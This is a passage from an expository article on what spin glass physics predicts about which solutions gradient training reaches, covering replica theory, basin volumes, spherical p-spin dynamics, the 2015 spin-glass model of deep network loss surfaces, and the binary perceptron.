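# What spin glass physics predicts about which solutions gradient training selects

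## Spin glasses, training and what counts as a prediction

Spin glass theory, named after certain magnetic alloys, is a branch of statistical physics that studies large systems whose parts interact at random. Since the 1980s, physicists have also applied it to artificial neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Gradient training changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the network fits its training data. Large networks usually have a great many solutions, meaning settings of the weights with a loss at or near zero. Each training run ends in just one solution, and two that fit the training data equally well can give quite different answers on new inputs. Physicists have tools for counting the solutions and finding what most of them have in common, and they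 have tried to use this information to predict which solutions training reaches.

### Random magnets and the replica method

The standard example of a spin glass is copper with a few iron atoms scattered through it. Each iron atom acts as a small magnet, or spin, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They found hidden patterns in the climate and in other complex phenomena* (2021) describes the oddity of the material: some pairs of spins tend to line up while other pairs tend to point in opposite directions. The most studied model of this is the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, in which every spin interacts with every other. Zecchina and Perrupato (2026), in *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions*, write its energy as

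$$E(s) = -\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

Each *s* is +1 or −1, depending on whether the spin points up or down. The couplings *J* are drawn at random from a bell curve and stay fixed while the spins flip. A positive coupling lowers the energy when its two spins agree, and a negative coupling lowers it when they disagree.

When couplings have random signs, usually no arrangement of the spins satisfies all of them, a condition physicists call frustration. For example, take three spins with two couplings of +1 and one of −1. Every arrangement violates at least one coupling, and six of the eight possible arrangements violate exactly one, so those six tie for the lowest energy, −1. If all three couplings were +1, only two arrangements (all up and all down) would share the lowest energy, −3. In a sample with thousands of spins, frustration produces enormous numbers of local minima, which are arrangements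 whose energy no single spin flip can lower.

A material in equilibrium at temperature *T* visits these arrangements with probabilities that follow the Gibbs distribution:

$$p(s) = \frac{e^{-\beta E(s)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_s e^{-\beta E(s)}, \qquad \beta = 1/T$$

The sum *Z* is the partition function. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one, and its logarithm gives the free energy, from which physicists derive the material's large-scale properties. For the three frustrated spins, *Z* = 6e^β + 2e^(−3β). At infinite temperature (β = 0), all eight arrangements are equally likely. At β = 1, the six lowest-energy arrangements hold more than 99% of the probability, and as β grows, the distribution approaches an even spread over those six.

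Since the couplings are random, *Z* differs from sample to sample, and its average can be badly misleading. Suppose *Z* is 10¹⁰ in 999 samples out of a thousand and 10³⁰ in the remaining one. The average is about 10²⁷, which is far from the value in any sample. The average of log₁₀ *Z* is 10.02, which is close to the value in all but one. In *The high-dimensional landscapes paradigm*, Ros and Fyodorov (2022) make the same point about counts of minima, where the average count is in general much larger than the count in a typical sample.

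The replica method computes the average of the logarithm. Logarithms of sums are hard to average directly, so the method starts from the identity

$$\mathbb{E}[\log Z] = \lim_{n \to 0} \frac{1}{n} \log \mathbb{E}[Z^n]$$

where 𝔼 stands for the average over the random couplings. For a whole number *n*, *Zⁿ* is the partition function of *n* copies of the system, all with the same couplings. Averaging over the couplings is then a routine integral. It removes the randomness, but at a price: the copies, which had nothing to do with one another before, now interact. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model they do so only through their overlaps. The overlap of two arrangements is the average, over all spins, of the product of the spin's value in one arrangement and its value in the other, so it is 1 for identical arrangements and near 0 for unrelated ones. The last step extends the result from whole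 numbers down to *n* = 0. That step has no general justification, and results from the replica method are often unproved for this reason.

Finishing the calculation requires guessing the pattern of overlaps among the copies. The copies are interchangeable, so the natural guess, called replica symmetry, gives every pair the same overlap. Zecchina and Perrupato recount that this guess turned out to be inconsistent at low temperatures. In 1979 Giorgio Parisi found the pattern that works, called replica symmetry breaking, in which the overlaps take a whole range of values. Physically, this means that at low temperature the likely arrangements split into many separate groups, and two copies of the same sample may settle in the same group, in related groups or in distant ones. The groups are related like members of a family tree. For any three of them, the two smallest of their three pairwise overlaps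 are equal, much as two siblings are equally distant from a cousin. Mathematicians later proved Parisi's solution correct for this model, and *Replica Theory and Spin Glasses* (Morone, Caltagirone and colleagues, 2014), a set of notes from Parisi's lectures, goes through the proof.

The same body of theory also uses the terms "complexity" and "typical". Complexity is the logarithm of the number of minima (or of other points where the landscape is level) divided by the number of variables, usually at a stated energy. With 1,000 variables, a complexity of 0.1 means e¹⁰⁰ minima, or about 10⁴³. A property is typical if the probability that it holds approaches one as the system grows. A typical solution has the properties that almost all solutions share when each counts equally, while an atypical solution belongs to a vanishing fraction with other properties.

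A tiny fraction of the solutions can still be a very large number of solutions. Nearly all sequences of 1,000 coin tosses have close to 500 heads. Sequences with exactly 900 heads make up only about 10⁻¹⁶¹ of the total, yet there are more than 10¹³⁹ of them, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time will almost always produce sequences of roughly that kind. A statement about typical solutions therefore predicts the result of picking a solution uniformly at random, but whether training resembles such a pick is a separate question.

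### From spins to weights

The physicist John Hopfield applied this theory to neural networks in 1982 with a network that stores memories at the low points of an energy landscape (*The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI*, Quanta Magazine, 2025). In Hopfield's network, the neurons are the spins, and the couplings between them hold the memories. In the study of training, the weights take the place of the spins instead, because they are the quantities that change, and the loss takes the place of the energy. The training data take the place of the random couplings, because they are sampled randomly and then stay fixed while the weights change.

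Each physical quantity then has a counterpart in learning. Zecchina and Perrupato define the energy as the number of training examples a network gets wrong. At zero temperature, the Gibbs distribution is uniform over the solutions, and *Z* is the number of solutions, or their volume if the weights are continuous. The replica method gives the logarithm of that number or volume for a typical dataset, and the overlap between two solutions drawn at random.

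The translation leaves out training. Given enough time, a physical material at a fixed temperature follows the Gibbs distribution. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient training, estimates the slope from random batches of data, which introduces noise. In *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) compare this noise to a temperature in their dictionary of physics and learning terms, but they add that it differs between directions and changes with the weights, so training need not settle into any Gibbs distribution.

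Judging how a solution does on new inputs also requires knowing the right answers. Theorists therefore use the teacher-student setting, in which a teacher network with fixed weights labels random inputs and a student network trains on the labelled examples. *Statistical physics of inference* (2015) presents this as the setting that most clearly shows the connection between learning from data and the physics of disordered systems. If the two networks are of the same type, the overlap between their weights indicates how much the student has learned. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) uses the overlap this way and treats the teacher and its dataset as the frozen disorder.

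For the simplest network, the perceptron, the overlap between the student's and teacher's weights determines the error rate exactly. A perceptron outputs only the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. If the inputs are independent draws from a bell curve, the two networks disagree on a fraction arccos(*R*)/π of new inputs, where *R* is the overlap of their weights (both scaled to the same length). At an overlap of 0 the student is guessing, and at 0.9 it errs on about 14% of inputs. Theorists like this setting largely because they can turn a calculation about weights into one about behavior.

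### Number, volume and the chance of arrival

"Most solutions" can mean several things depending on how the solutions are weighted, and people often switch between these meanings when arguing about training. One can weight every separate minimum equally, or weight each by the volume of weight space around it where the loss stays low. The third option, and the only one that describes training, is to weight each minimum by the probability that training from a random start ends there.

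Picking a basin at random can give a very different result from picking a low-loss point at random. The volume of a ball in *d* dimensions grows as its radius to the power *d*, so in 100 dimensions a low-loss basin of radius 0.1 has (0.1/0.01)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ times the volume of one of radius 0.01. Suppose the landscape has one wide basin and 10⁵⁰ narrow ones. A basin picked at random will almost certainly be narrow, but a low-loss point picked at random will almost certainly lie in the wide basin, which has 10⁵⁰ times the volume of all the narrow ones combined. It would take 10¹⁰⁰ narrow basins to equal the volume of the wide one. Spin glass calculations account for both number and size by adding the complexity of a family of minima to the logarithm of the volume of each one, with both divided by the number of dimensions. The family with the largest sum dominates the volume.

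Which basin training enters depends on where the run starts and on the shape of the landscape between there and the low-loss regions, where the loss is still much higher, so neither figure is enough to determine it. Most runs that start in a broad funnel will end in the basin at its bottom, even if that basin is tiny.

Real networks have far more than 100 dimensions, so the differences in volume can be far larger. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) trained two copies of an image classifier on photographs of house numbers. They trained one normally and the other with an added term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but the normal copy scored 97.1% on test images and the other 28.2%. They estimated that the low-loss volume around good minima was at least 10,000 orders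 of magnitude larger than that around bad ones, and concluded that training avoids bad minima largely because it has almost no chance of finding them. The estimate is rough because it is based on how far one can move from a minimum along random straight lines before the loss rises. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) showed in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that this method can underestimate the true volume by millions of orders of magnitude. The finding that good minima have more volume is probably more reliable than the estimated size of the difference. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) also point out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that a class of small minima can still hold the most volume in total if there are enough of them, so comparing individual minima does not settle which class is larger.

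Scherlis and Belrose also distinguish two regions that are both called basins. One is the neighborhood of a minimum where the loss is low. The other is the basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which descent leads to that minimum, including points where the loss is high. If the starting point is uniformly random and descent is deterministic, the chance of reaching the minimum is the volume of its basin of attraction. The volume of the low-loss neighborhood is a different quantity and may be a poor guide to that chance. Casiulis and Martiniani (2022), in *When you can't count, sample! Computable entropies beyond equilibrium from basin volumes*, explain that intuition fails here because most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies far from the center, in long thin arms. Even in a 100-dimensional cube, the largest ball that fits inside fills only about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ of the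 volume.

Nobody can fully map a neural network's basins of attraction, but researchers can come close for small physical systems. Hagh, Liu and Nagel (2026), in *Basin-volume distributions in monodisperse particle packings and their role in memory formation*, placed 67 identical soft spheres at random in a box, let them move downhill in energy until they jammed, and repeated this more than two billion times. More than ten million different packings came up at least twice, and these accounted for over 98% of the starting points. Small basins vastly outnumbered large ones but together covered almost none of the starting points. The chance of ending in a given packing fell roughly in proportion to its rank, so about as many runs ended in the packings ranked 11 to 100 as in those ranked 100,001 to 1,000,000. Predicting the outcome by simply counting packings would have failed completely. Using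 energy to predict individual packings would not have worked much better, since the packing with the third-lowest energy turned up exactly once.

Counting solutions does predict how often each kind is found in one special case, when all the basins of attraction are the same size. In *Numerical test of the Edwards conjecture*, Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues (2016) compared two entropies for packings of 64 disks, one that counts every packing equally and one that weights each by its probability of occurring. The two entropies differed at high densities and converged only as the density fell to the point where the disks are just barely jammed, because the basins all approach the same size there. There is no reason to expect equal basins in a neural network, so the number of solutions of a given kind is weak evidence about how often training finds that kind.

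The volumes of basins of attraction are also an imperfect guide to training, because networks do not start from uniformly random weights, training takes finite and noisy steps, and the basins change with the descent rule.

### Loss level, geometry and function

A theory of training can make three kinds of prediction, and it can succeed at one kind and fail at another. The least demanding kind is about the loss level, or how low the loss is when training stops. A more demanding kind is about geometry, or what the region of weight space where training stops is like. The most demanding kind is about the function, or what the trained network computes on inputs outside its training data.

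Even the loss level does not follow from the landscape alone. In *Quenches in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, Erba, Behrens and colleagues (2024) ran several descent rules on the same spin glass energy, with up to 40,000 spins. The greedy rule always flips the spin that lowers the energy most, and the reluctant rule flips the one that lowers it least. Extrapolated to infinite size, the final energy per spin is about −0.723 for the greedy rule, −0.726 for flipping at random among the spins that lower the energy, and −0.764 for the reluctant rule. The reluctant rule's result matches the lowest possible value, −0.763, within the error of the estimate. This rule takes longer, and theorists still can't explain why it ends lowest. Replica theory gives the minimum energy very precisely, but that minimum would have been a wrong prediction of the final energy for two of these three rules.

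Geometric predictions concern, for example, whether a solution has many others close by (measured by local entropy), whether the loss rises steeply around it (its sharpness), or whether a path of low loss joins it to other solutions. Spin glass theory is strongest here, since overlaps and complexities are geometric quantities. But a correct prediction that training reaches a wide basin may not be enough to predict the network's accuracy. The better of the two house-number classifiers was in the wider basin, but Fan and colleagues found cases where networks in wider basins did worse. They trained networks on small and larger fractions of MNIST, a collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and then measured all the basins using only the small dataset. The networks trained on less data were in much wider basins and were much worse at reading new digits.

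Predictions about the function depend on where the new inputs come from. The arccos formula for the perceptron holds when they come from the same distribution as the training inputs. If they instead vary mostly in directions where the student's weights differ from the teacher's, the same student with the same overlap will make more mistakes. A forecast of test accuracy does not cover these out-of-distribution inputs.

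Different goals can lead to the same actions in every situation the training data cover, so we may not be able to tell from a low loss or the shape of the minimum which goal an AI system has learned. The difference appears only in what the system does on new inputs, so a prediction about its goals has to be a prediction about the function the system computes.

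## Spherical spin glasses and deep networks modelled on them

The spins of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model can only flip, whereas gradient training changes weights by small amounts. The spherical p-spin model allows small changes by letting every spin be a real number. Physicists can calculate where gradient descent from a random start ends up in this model, so it is a good test of whether the shape of a landscape predicts where descent ends. In 2015 it also became a well-known model of the loss of deep networks.

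### A random landscape for continuous variables

The model has *N* spins whose squares must add up to *N*, so every arrangement is a point on a sphere in *N* dimensions. In the pure three-spin version (*p* = 3), every triple of spins contributes to the energy:

$$H(\sigma) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j,k} J_{ijk}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j\sigma_k$$

The couplings *J* are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. For other values of *p*, the spins interact in groups of *p*. The statistics of this landscape follow entirely from how the energies of two arrangements vary together:

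$$\mathbb{E}[H(\sigma)H(\sigma')] = N f(q), \qquad q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sigma_i\sigma'_i$$

Here *q* is the overlap, and *f*(*q*) = *q^p* in a pure model. The function *f* describes how quickly the energy changes from place to place. At an overlap of 0.9, the energies of two arrangements have a correlation of 0.73 if *p* = 3 but only 0.35 if *p* = 10, so a larger *p* means a more rugged landscape. A mixed model adds the energies of two pure ones, which gives

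$$f(q) = \lambda q^p + (1-\lambda)q^s$$

with a weight λ between 0 and 1. The (3+4) model, for example, combines groups of three with groups of four. All the energies below are per spin and scaled so that *f*(1) = 1.

Gradient flow on the sphere follows the equation

$$\frac{d\sigma_i}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial \sigma_i} - \mu(t)\,\sigma_i$$

where the term with μ keeps the spins on the sphere. There is one such equation for each spin, and they are all coupled. When *N* is very large, however, two functions are enough to describe the motion. The correlation *C*(*t*, *t′*) is the overlap between the arrangements at times *t* and *t′*. The response *R*(*t*, *t′*) measures how much a small push at the earlier time *t′* shifts the spins at time *t*. Leticia Cugliandolo and Jorge Kurchan worked out the long-time behavior of these functions for the pure model in 1993. Lang, Citro and colleagues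 (2026), in *Aging Phase Diagram and Exact Asymptotic Energies of Mixed Spherical Spin Glasses*, give the equations for a random start. With the shorthand *D*(*t*, *s*) = *f′*(*C*(*t*, *s*)) and *K*(*t*, *s*) = *f″*(*C*(*t*, *s*)) *R*(*t*, *s*), they become

$$\frac{\partial C(t,t')}{\partial t} = \int_0^t K(t,s)\,C(s,t')\,ds + \int_0^{t'} D(t,s)\,R(t',s)\,ds - \mu(t)\,C(t,t')$$

$$\frac{\partial R(t,t')}{\partial t} = \int_{t'}^t K(t,s)\,R(s,t')\,ds - \mu(t)\,R(t,t')$$

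The integrals over past times appear because the couplings never change. When a spin moves, it pulls on the other spins, which later pull back through the same couplings. This gives the terms with *K*. The forces on the spins are also similar whenever the spins are close to an earlier arrangement, which gives the term with *D*. *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (Pacco, 2025) derives such equations using dynamical mean-field theory, which replaces the whole system with one representative spin. This spin is subject to a random force and a delayed effect of its own past, and the statistics of the force must agree with the motion it produces. A computer can solve the equations step by step without drawing any couplings, since each step depends only on earlier times.

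The solutions show aging, meaning that the spins move more slowly the longer the flow has run. After the flow has run for a time *t_w*, the further time needed for the overlap with the current arrangement to fall to one half grows with *t_w*. In equilibrium it would not depend on *t_w*. The spins never stop completely, and given enough time the overlap with any earlier arrangement falls to zero. The energy meanwhile approaches a limit.

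### Where gradient flow stops

The limit follows from the curvature of the landscape. At a point where the slope is zero, the eigenvalues of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) form a semicircular distribution centered at μ, with a half-width of 2√*f″*(1). If μ is larger than the half-width, every direction curves upward and the point is a minimum. If μ is smaller, a finite fraction of directions curve downward and the point is a saddle. When the two are equal, the directions with the least curvature are flat, and physicists call the minimum marginal.

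In a pure model, μ always equals −*pE* at such points, where *E* is the energy per spin. The energy therefore determines the curvature, and marginal minima exist at a single energy, called the threshold:

$$E_{th} = -2\sqrt{\frac{p-1}{p}}$$

For *p* = 3 the threshold energy is −1.633. Above it, nearly all points with zero slope are saddles with many downhill directions, and below it nearly all are minima. Gradient flow from a random start passes the saddles and levels off at the threshold, where the downhill directions run out. Pacco's numerical solution of the equations for *p* = 3 converges to this value. The lowest energy in the landscape is −1.657, where the complexity of the minima falls to zero, so the flow ends about 1.4% short of the lowest energy however long it runs.

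In this case, counting minima would have given the right final energy for descent, because descent stops at the threshold and most minima lie just below it. The complexity of the minima rises from zero at the lowest energy to ½ ln 2 − ⅓, or about 0.013, at the threshold. With 10,000 spins, that amounts to roughly 10⁵⁷ minima.

All of this assumes that *N* goes to infinity before the running time does. In a finite system with some thermal noise, the spins can eventually climb out of a minimum and reach a lower one, but this takes extremely long. *Spectral Gap Bounds for Langevin Dynamics in Mixed Spherical Spin Glasses* (Badiei Khuzani, 2026) proves lower bounds on the time such noisy dynamics needs to equilibrate, for a class of models with only even powers of at least four. At low temperature this time grows exponentially with *N*.

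### Better starting points in mixed models

In mixed models, energy no longer determines curvature. At a given energy, μ can take a range of values, so marginal minima exist over a band of energies, and we cannot infer the final energy just from knowing that descent ends at a marginal minimum.

Folena, Franz and Ricci-Tersenghi (2020), in *Rethinking mean-field glassy dynamics and its relation with the energy landscape*, studied gradient flow in the (3+4) model with equal weights. They started the flow from equilibrium at a chosen temperature. Infinite temperature gives a random start, and lower temperatures give starts that are already fairly low in energy. From hot starts, the energy approached −1.6905, the value predicted for a flow whose overlap with its start decays to zero. The gap to this value shrank as a power of time, with an exponent of about −0.66.

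Even from a random start, descent ends in rarer and lower minima than simple counting would suggest. By the formula Folena and colleagues use to count stationary points, the most numerous minima of this model have an energy of −1.68, slightly above the −1.6905 at which descent stops. In a system of 10,000 spins, the minima at −1.68 outnumber those at −1.6905 by almost a trillion to one.

Colder starts led to even lower energies. The system can reach equilibrium down to a temperature of about 0.805. From starts not far above this temperature, the energy fell below the threshold of −1.6905, and the overlap with the starting arrangement seemed to level off above zero. An approximate calculation puts the onset of this effect near a temperature of 0.91. In the pure three-spin model, used for comparison, every start above the corresponding freezing temperature led to the same threshold energy.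 The numerical solutions of the (3+4) model reached only moderate times, so the final energies are extrapolations. It is more certain that the energy ends below the threshold, because gradient flow cannot raise the energy once it has fallen below −1.6905.

In *Gradient descent dynamics in the mixed p-spin spherical model* (2020), Folena, Franz and Ricci-Tersenghi also checked the effect by simulating actual spins. Their results for a (2+3) model with up to 32,768 spins closely matched the equations for infinite *N*. They also did many runs on single samples of 2,000 and 4,000 spins. The final energy depended on the starting temperature in the (2+3) model, with a recognizable onset, but they found no such onset in the three-spin model.

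The geometric prediction that the flow approaches marginal minima still held for almost all of these starts. Folena and colleagues then tried to work out which marginal minima it approaches by counting the minima with a given energy, curvature and overlap with the start, and looking for the energy at which marginal minima dominate. This energy moved in the right direction as the overlap increased, but other properties of the minima they identified this way did not match those of the minima the flow approached. The problem was still open when they published. They expect it to matter for machine learning whenever an algorithm starts from a carefully chosen point. Fine-tuning a trained network is probably the most familiar case.

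### Exact energies for random starts

For mixed models, even the theory of random starts was incomplete until recently. Extending the threshold formula from pure to mixed models gives impossibly low final energies for some mixtures, below what any known fast algorithm can reach. In August 2026, Lang and colleagues explained that the formula fails because it assumes a single effective temperature for the slow part of the motion, which is often false.

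An effective temperature compares two things: how strongly the spins respond to a push and how much they move around without one. In equilibrium, the actual temperature fixes the ratio between them. In an aging system, the ratio can depend on how far the spins have moved, as measured by *C*:

$$R(t,t') = X[C]\,\frac{\partial C(t,t')}{\partial t'}$$

The effective temperature is 1/*X*. Gradient flow has no thermal noise, but its slow drift has a positive effective temperature, which can vary between stages of the drift.

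Lang and colleagues mapped how the effective temperatures depend on the mixture. The (2+4) model has one effective temperature when the weight λ of the pair interactions is below 2/3. Between 2/3 and 12/13, a single temperature applies to the small movements (high *C*) and a continuous range applies to the large ones. Above 12/13, the range is continuous throughout. The (2+*s*) models with other values of *s* above 3 go through the same sequence, with the boundaries at different values of λ. The (3+*s*) models have a single effective temperature for every λ if *s* is below 10, while for larger *s* there are also phases with two separate temperatures. The equilibrium phase diagram has the same phases in the same order but different boundaries, so a study of equilibrium alone would assign some mixtures to the wrong phase.

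Once *X* is known, the final energy follows:

$$E_\infty = -\frac{f'(1)}{\sqrt{f''(1)}} - \int_0^1 f'(c)\,X[c]\,dc$$

For a single effective temperature, *X* is the constant √*f″*(1)/*f′*(1) − 1/√*f″*(1). The (2+3) model with equal weights has *f′*(1) = 2.5 and *f″*(1) = 4, so *X* = 0.3 and the flow ends at an energy of −1.25 − 0.3 = −1.55. The same calculation gives final energies of −1.6905 for the (3+4) model and −1.633 for the pure three-spin model.

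Lang and colleagues compare these energies with the algorithmic bound,

$$E_{alg} = -\int_0^1 \sqrt{f''(c)}\,dc$$

which is the lowest energy that known algorithms reach in a time that grows only polynomially with *N*. If *f* contains only even powers, mathematicians have proved that no stable algorithm, meaning one whose output changes little when the couplings change slightly, can do better. They conjecture the same for other mixtures. Gradient flow that runs for a bounded time is stable in this sense. In the (2+3) example, *f″*(*c*) = 1 + 3*c*, so the bound is −14/9, or about −1.556, and gradient flow stops just above it. In the (3+4) model the bound is about −1.6995, compared with −1.6905 for gradient flow.

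In pure models, gradient flow reaches the bound. In mixtures, it does so only if *p* = 2, *s* is greater than 3 and λ is large enough for the range of effective temperatures to be fully continuous. The proof covers the (2+4) model because it has only even powers, and there λ must be at least 12/13. In mixtures whose smallest groups have three or more spins, gradient flow always stays above the bound. Plain descent is therefore as good as any known fast method in some landscapes, while more elaborate algorithms can do better in others.

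The calculation relies on unproved assumptions. For some mixtures the equations have several stable solutions, and Lang and colleagues assume that the flow selects the one with the highest energy, because it would reach that one first on its way down. They tested this by solving the full equations for two mixtures, one with two effective temperatures and one with a partly continuous range. In both cases the curves moved toward the predicted shape, but so slowly that they had not reached it when the computation ended. The theory also applies only to random starts, and the prepared starts that Folena and colleagues studied still have no comparable solution.

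### The 2015 model of deep networks

By the mid-2010s, people who trained large networks had noticed that different random starts led to different minima that performed about equally well. *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2015) proposed that the spherical spin glass explains this.

They considered networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. The output of such a network is exactly equal to a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input value multiplied by all the weights along the way, or nothing if any unit on the path is inactive. With *H* layers of weights, each term contains a product of *H* weights, much as each term in the *p*-spin energy contains a product of *p* spins.

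Choromanska and colleagues made several approximations to turn a network into a spin glass. For example, a network with 784 inputs (one for each pixel of a small image), two hidden layers of 100 units and one output has 88,500 weights and 7.84 million paths. Each pixel value feeds 10,000 of these paths, but they gave every path its own independent random input. They also assumed that every path is active with the same probability, regardless of the input. In a real network, the input and the weights determine which units are active, so the output is not just a weighted sum of the inputs.

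Earlier research had found that up to 95% of a network's parameters can be redundant, so Choromanska and colleagues also assumed that a small set of distinct weights could stand in for all of them. They set the size of this set, Λ, to the *H*-th root of the number of paths, and assumed that every combination of *H* distinct weights occurs equally often among the paths. They then fixed the sum of the squared weights, which puts the weights on a sphere. The result is an *H*-spin spherical model with Λ spins. The example network, with 88,500 weights, becomes a three-spin glass with about 199 spins.

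Choromanska and colleagues could then apply existing theorems about the stationary points of spherical spin glasses. These theorems rest on the Kac–Rice formula, which gives the average number of points where a random function has zero slope. For *H* = 3, they imply that nearly all minima of a large system have energies between −1.657 and −1.633 per spin. The lowest part of this band contains only minima. Saddles with one downward direction appear a little higher up, then saddles with two, and so on. Above the band, almost all stationary points are saddles with a great many downward directions. Minima far above the best one should therefore become vanishingly rare as networks grow. Choromanska and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that SGD ends in the band. The physics described above supports this conjecture for the pure model with a random start, where gradient flow stops right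 at the band's upper edge. But the pure model is a special case in which energy determines curvature, and there is no obvious reason why the loss of a real network should have this property.

The experiments used MNIST images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels and networks with one hidden layer of 25 to 500 units, with each size trained from 1,000 random starts. They also included descent on simulated spin glasses with 25 to 500 spins. In both cases, small systems gave widely scattered final losses, including some poor ones, and large systems gave losses that were close together. The networks also ended at points where only about 1% of directions or fewer led downward, as expected for points in or near the band.

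This experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because it did not test the claim about exponentially many good minima in a case where the theory makes that claim. Under the mapping, a network with one hidden layer has *H* = 2, and Pacco points out that the spherical two-spin model does not have a positive complexity. Its band has zero width, and the model does not have a large number of minima. The narrowing also has more ordinary explanations, because quantities that depend on many units often vary less as the number of units grows.

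Choromanska and colleagues called their assumptions "possibly unrealistic" and wrote that they ignored the dependence between paths because no existing theory could handle it. Some of them described the problems more fully in a separate paper the same year. In the thesis *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks*, Baskerville (2023) regards random data and independence as strong simplifications, but common ones in the study of complicated systems. Baskerville is more troubled by the restriction to ReLUs, because other activation functions work equally well in practice, and an explanation that holds for only one of them would probably be an accident of the calculation. The thesis removes this restriction and obtains a similar banded structure for general activation functions. It also models generative adversarial networks as two interacting spin glasses, one for the network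 that produces artificial data and one for the network that tries to tell them from real data.

### Trained networks against the model

The curvature of real networks' loss suggests that the spin glass model does not fit them, even with a more general derivation. The Hessian eigenvalues of a spherical spin glass are distributed in a semicircle. Baskerville cites several experimental studies of deep networks that instead found a few very large eigenvalues far from the rest and a great many close to zero. A trained network has far more flat directions than a spin glass at the threshold, where the softest directions are just barely flat.

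Baskerville raises a second doubt, which would remain even if the spin glass described the average landscape perfectly. Gradient training runs for a limited time and visits a tiny part of the landscape, so the average properties of all minima may have little influence on it. Some of the evidence comes from Baity-Jesi and colleagues, who compared the training of deep networks directly with the dynamics of glassy systems in 2018. Baskerville also cites Folena and colleagues on mixed models. If the final energy depends on the starting point in a landscape as simple as that of the (3+4) model, a count of minima that ignores the starting point is unlikely to be enough to predict where a neural network's training ends.

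In *Exploring Loss Landscapes through the Lens of Spin Glass Theory*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for the hierarchy of states that replica symmetry breaking produces. They trained the same one-hidden-layer network on MNIST 200 times and measured the distance between the weights of every pair of trained copies. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the network's output, so they first reordered the hidden units in each solution to reduce this effect. With up to 256 hidden units, the distances followed a single bell curve. With 512 and 1,024 units, the distances had several peaks (five in the largest network), which suggests that the solutions form clusters. They then grouped the solutions with an algorithm that repeatedly merges the closest groups, and noted that the resulting tree and blocks resemble the pattern of overlaps in a spin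 glass.

The resemblance is only visual. An algorithm that merges groups step by step will produce a tree from any data, and one of the two distance measures that Liao and colleagues used showed blocks even for the network with 256 units, where the plain distances had no visible structure. A better test would take three solutions at a time and check whether the two smallest of their three overlaps are equal, as Parisi's solution requires. These solutions are also the endpoints of training runs, whereas replica symmetry breaking describes arrangements drawn from the Gibbs distribution.

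The clusters also depended on the training method. They appeared with Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, but not with ordinary SGD. Both methods had the same loss landscape, so the cause of the clusters must involve how Adam moves through it. A theory of the landscape alone could not have predicted when they would appear.

For spherical spin glasses, theory predicts very precisely the loss level that descent reaches from a random start, and it predicts that descent ends at marginal minima. For neural networks, the 2015 model got a qualitative trend in the loss level right but the curvature wrong. It could not have predicted anything about the function a network learns, because its results do not depend on the correct labels. With random inputs, the modelled output is as likely to be positive as negative, so multiplying it by a label of +1 or −1 leaves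 its statistics unchanged. The model therefore assigns the same landscape to a network trained on correct labels and to one trained on random labels.

The MNIST experiment gives some idea of how much this omission matters. Choromanska and colleagues measured the correlation between training loss and test loss across their 1,000 runs at each network size. It fell steadily from 0.76 for networks with 25 hidden units to 0.41 for those with 500, where differences in training loss accounted for only about 17% of the variation in test loss. Part of the decline may reflect the narrower range of training losses in large networks.

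## The binary perceptron, where algorithms find exceptional solutions

The binary perceptron is a perceptron whose weights can only be +1 or −1. It is far simpler than the networks that Choromanska and colleagues tried to describe, but it does learn from labelled examples, so a theory of its solutions can also predict how well they do on new inputs. For decades, physicists' calculations suggested that almost all of its solutions are out of reach, yet simple algorithms find solutions. Several proofs from 2026 largely explain why: the algorithms find extremely rare solutions.

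### A network with weights of plus or minus one

In the storage version of the problem, the training set consists of α*N* random inputs for a perceptron with *N* weights, each with a random label of +1 or −1. Reversing the signs of both an input and its label makes no difference to which weights fit it, so we can assume that every label is +1. A solution is then a list of signs *W* that satisfies

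$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{i=1}^{N} W_i\,\xi_i^{\mu} \ge \kappa \qquad \text{for every input } \xi^{\mu}$$

The number α is the constraint density. The margin κ is zero in the standard problem. A positive κ requires the network to classify every example correctly by at least that margin.

A network with 1,000 weights has about 10³⁰¹ possible settings. Each constraint rules out half of the remaining settings on average, so 400 constraints leave about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰. In 1989, Krauth and Mézard used the replica method to predict that solutions disappear at a density of about α = 0.833. The average count suggests they would last until α = 1, but it is misleading here, just as the average of *Z* was for spin glasses. Ding and Sun showed that solutions exist below the predicted density, and Huang showed that none exist above it, but both proofs assumed numerical conditions that nobody had fully verified.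 *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (Shmalo, July 2026) verified the remaining conditions, completing the proof.

The problem also has a teacher-student version, in which the teacher is another binary perceptron with random weights. The teacher is always a solution. Below a density of about 1.245 there are exponentially many others, and above it the teacher is the only one.

### Why learning looked hopeless

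Krauth and Mézard's calculation also suggested that typical solutions below 0.833 lie in tiny groups, very far from one another. Huang, Wong and Kabashima's *Entropy landscape of solutions in the binary perceptron problem* (2013) found that the distance between solutions stays above zero up to the density where they disappear, whereas it shrinks to zero in a perceptron with continuous weights. Huang and Kabashima's *Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses* (2014) used the replica method to calculate how many other solutions lie at each distance from one chosen uniformly at random.

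The distance *d* between two solutions is the fraction of weights in which they differ, so their overlap is 1 − 2*d*. For small distances, the local entropy around a typical solution behaves roughly like

$$S(d) \approx d\ln\frac{1}{d} - c\,\alpha\sqrt{d}$$

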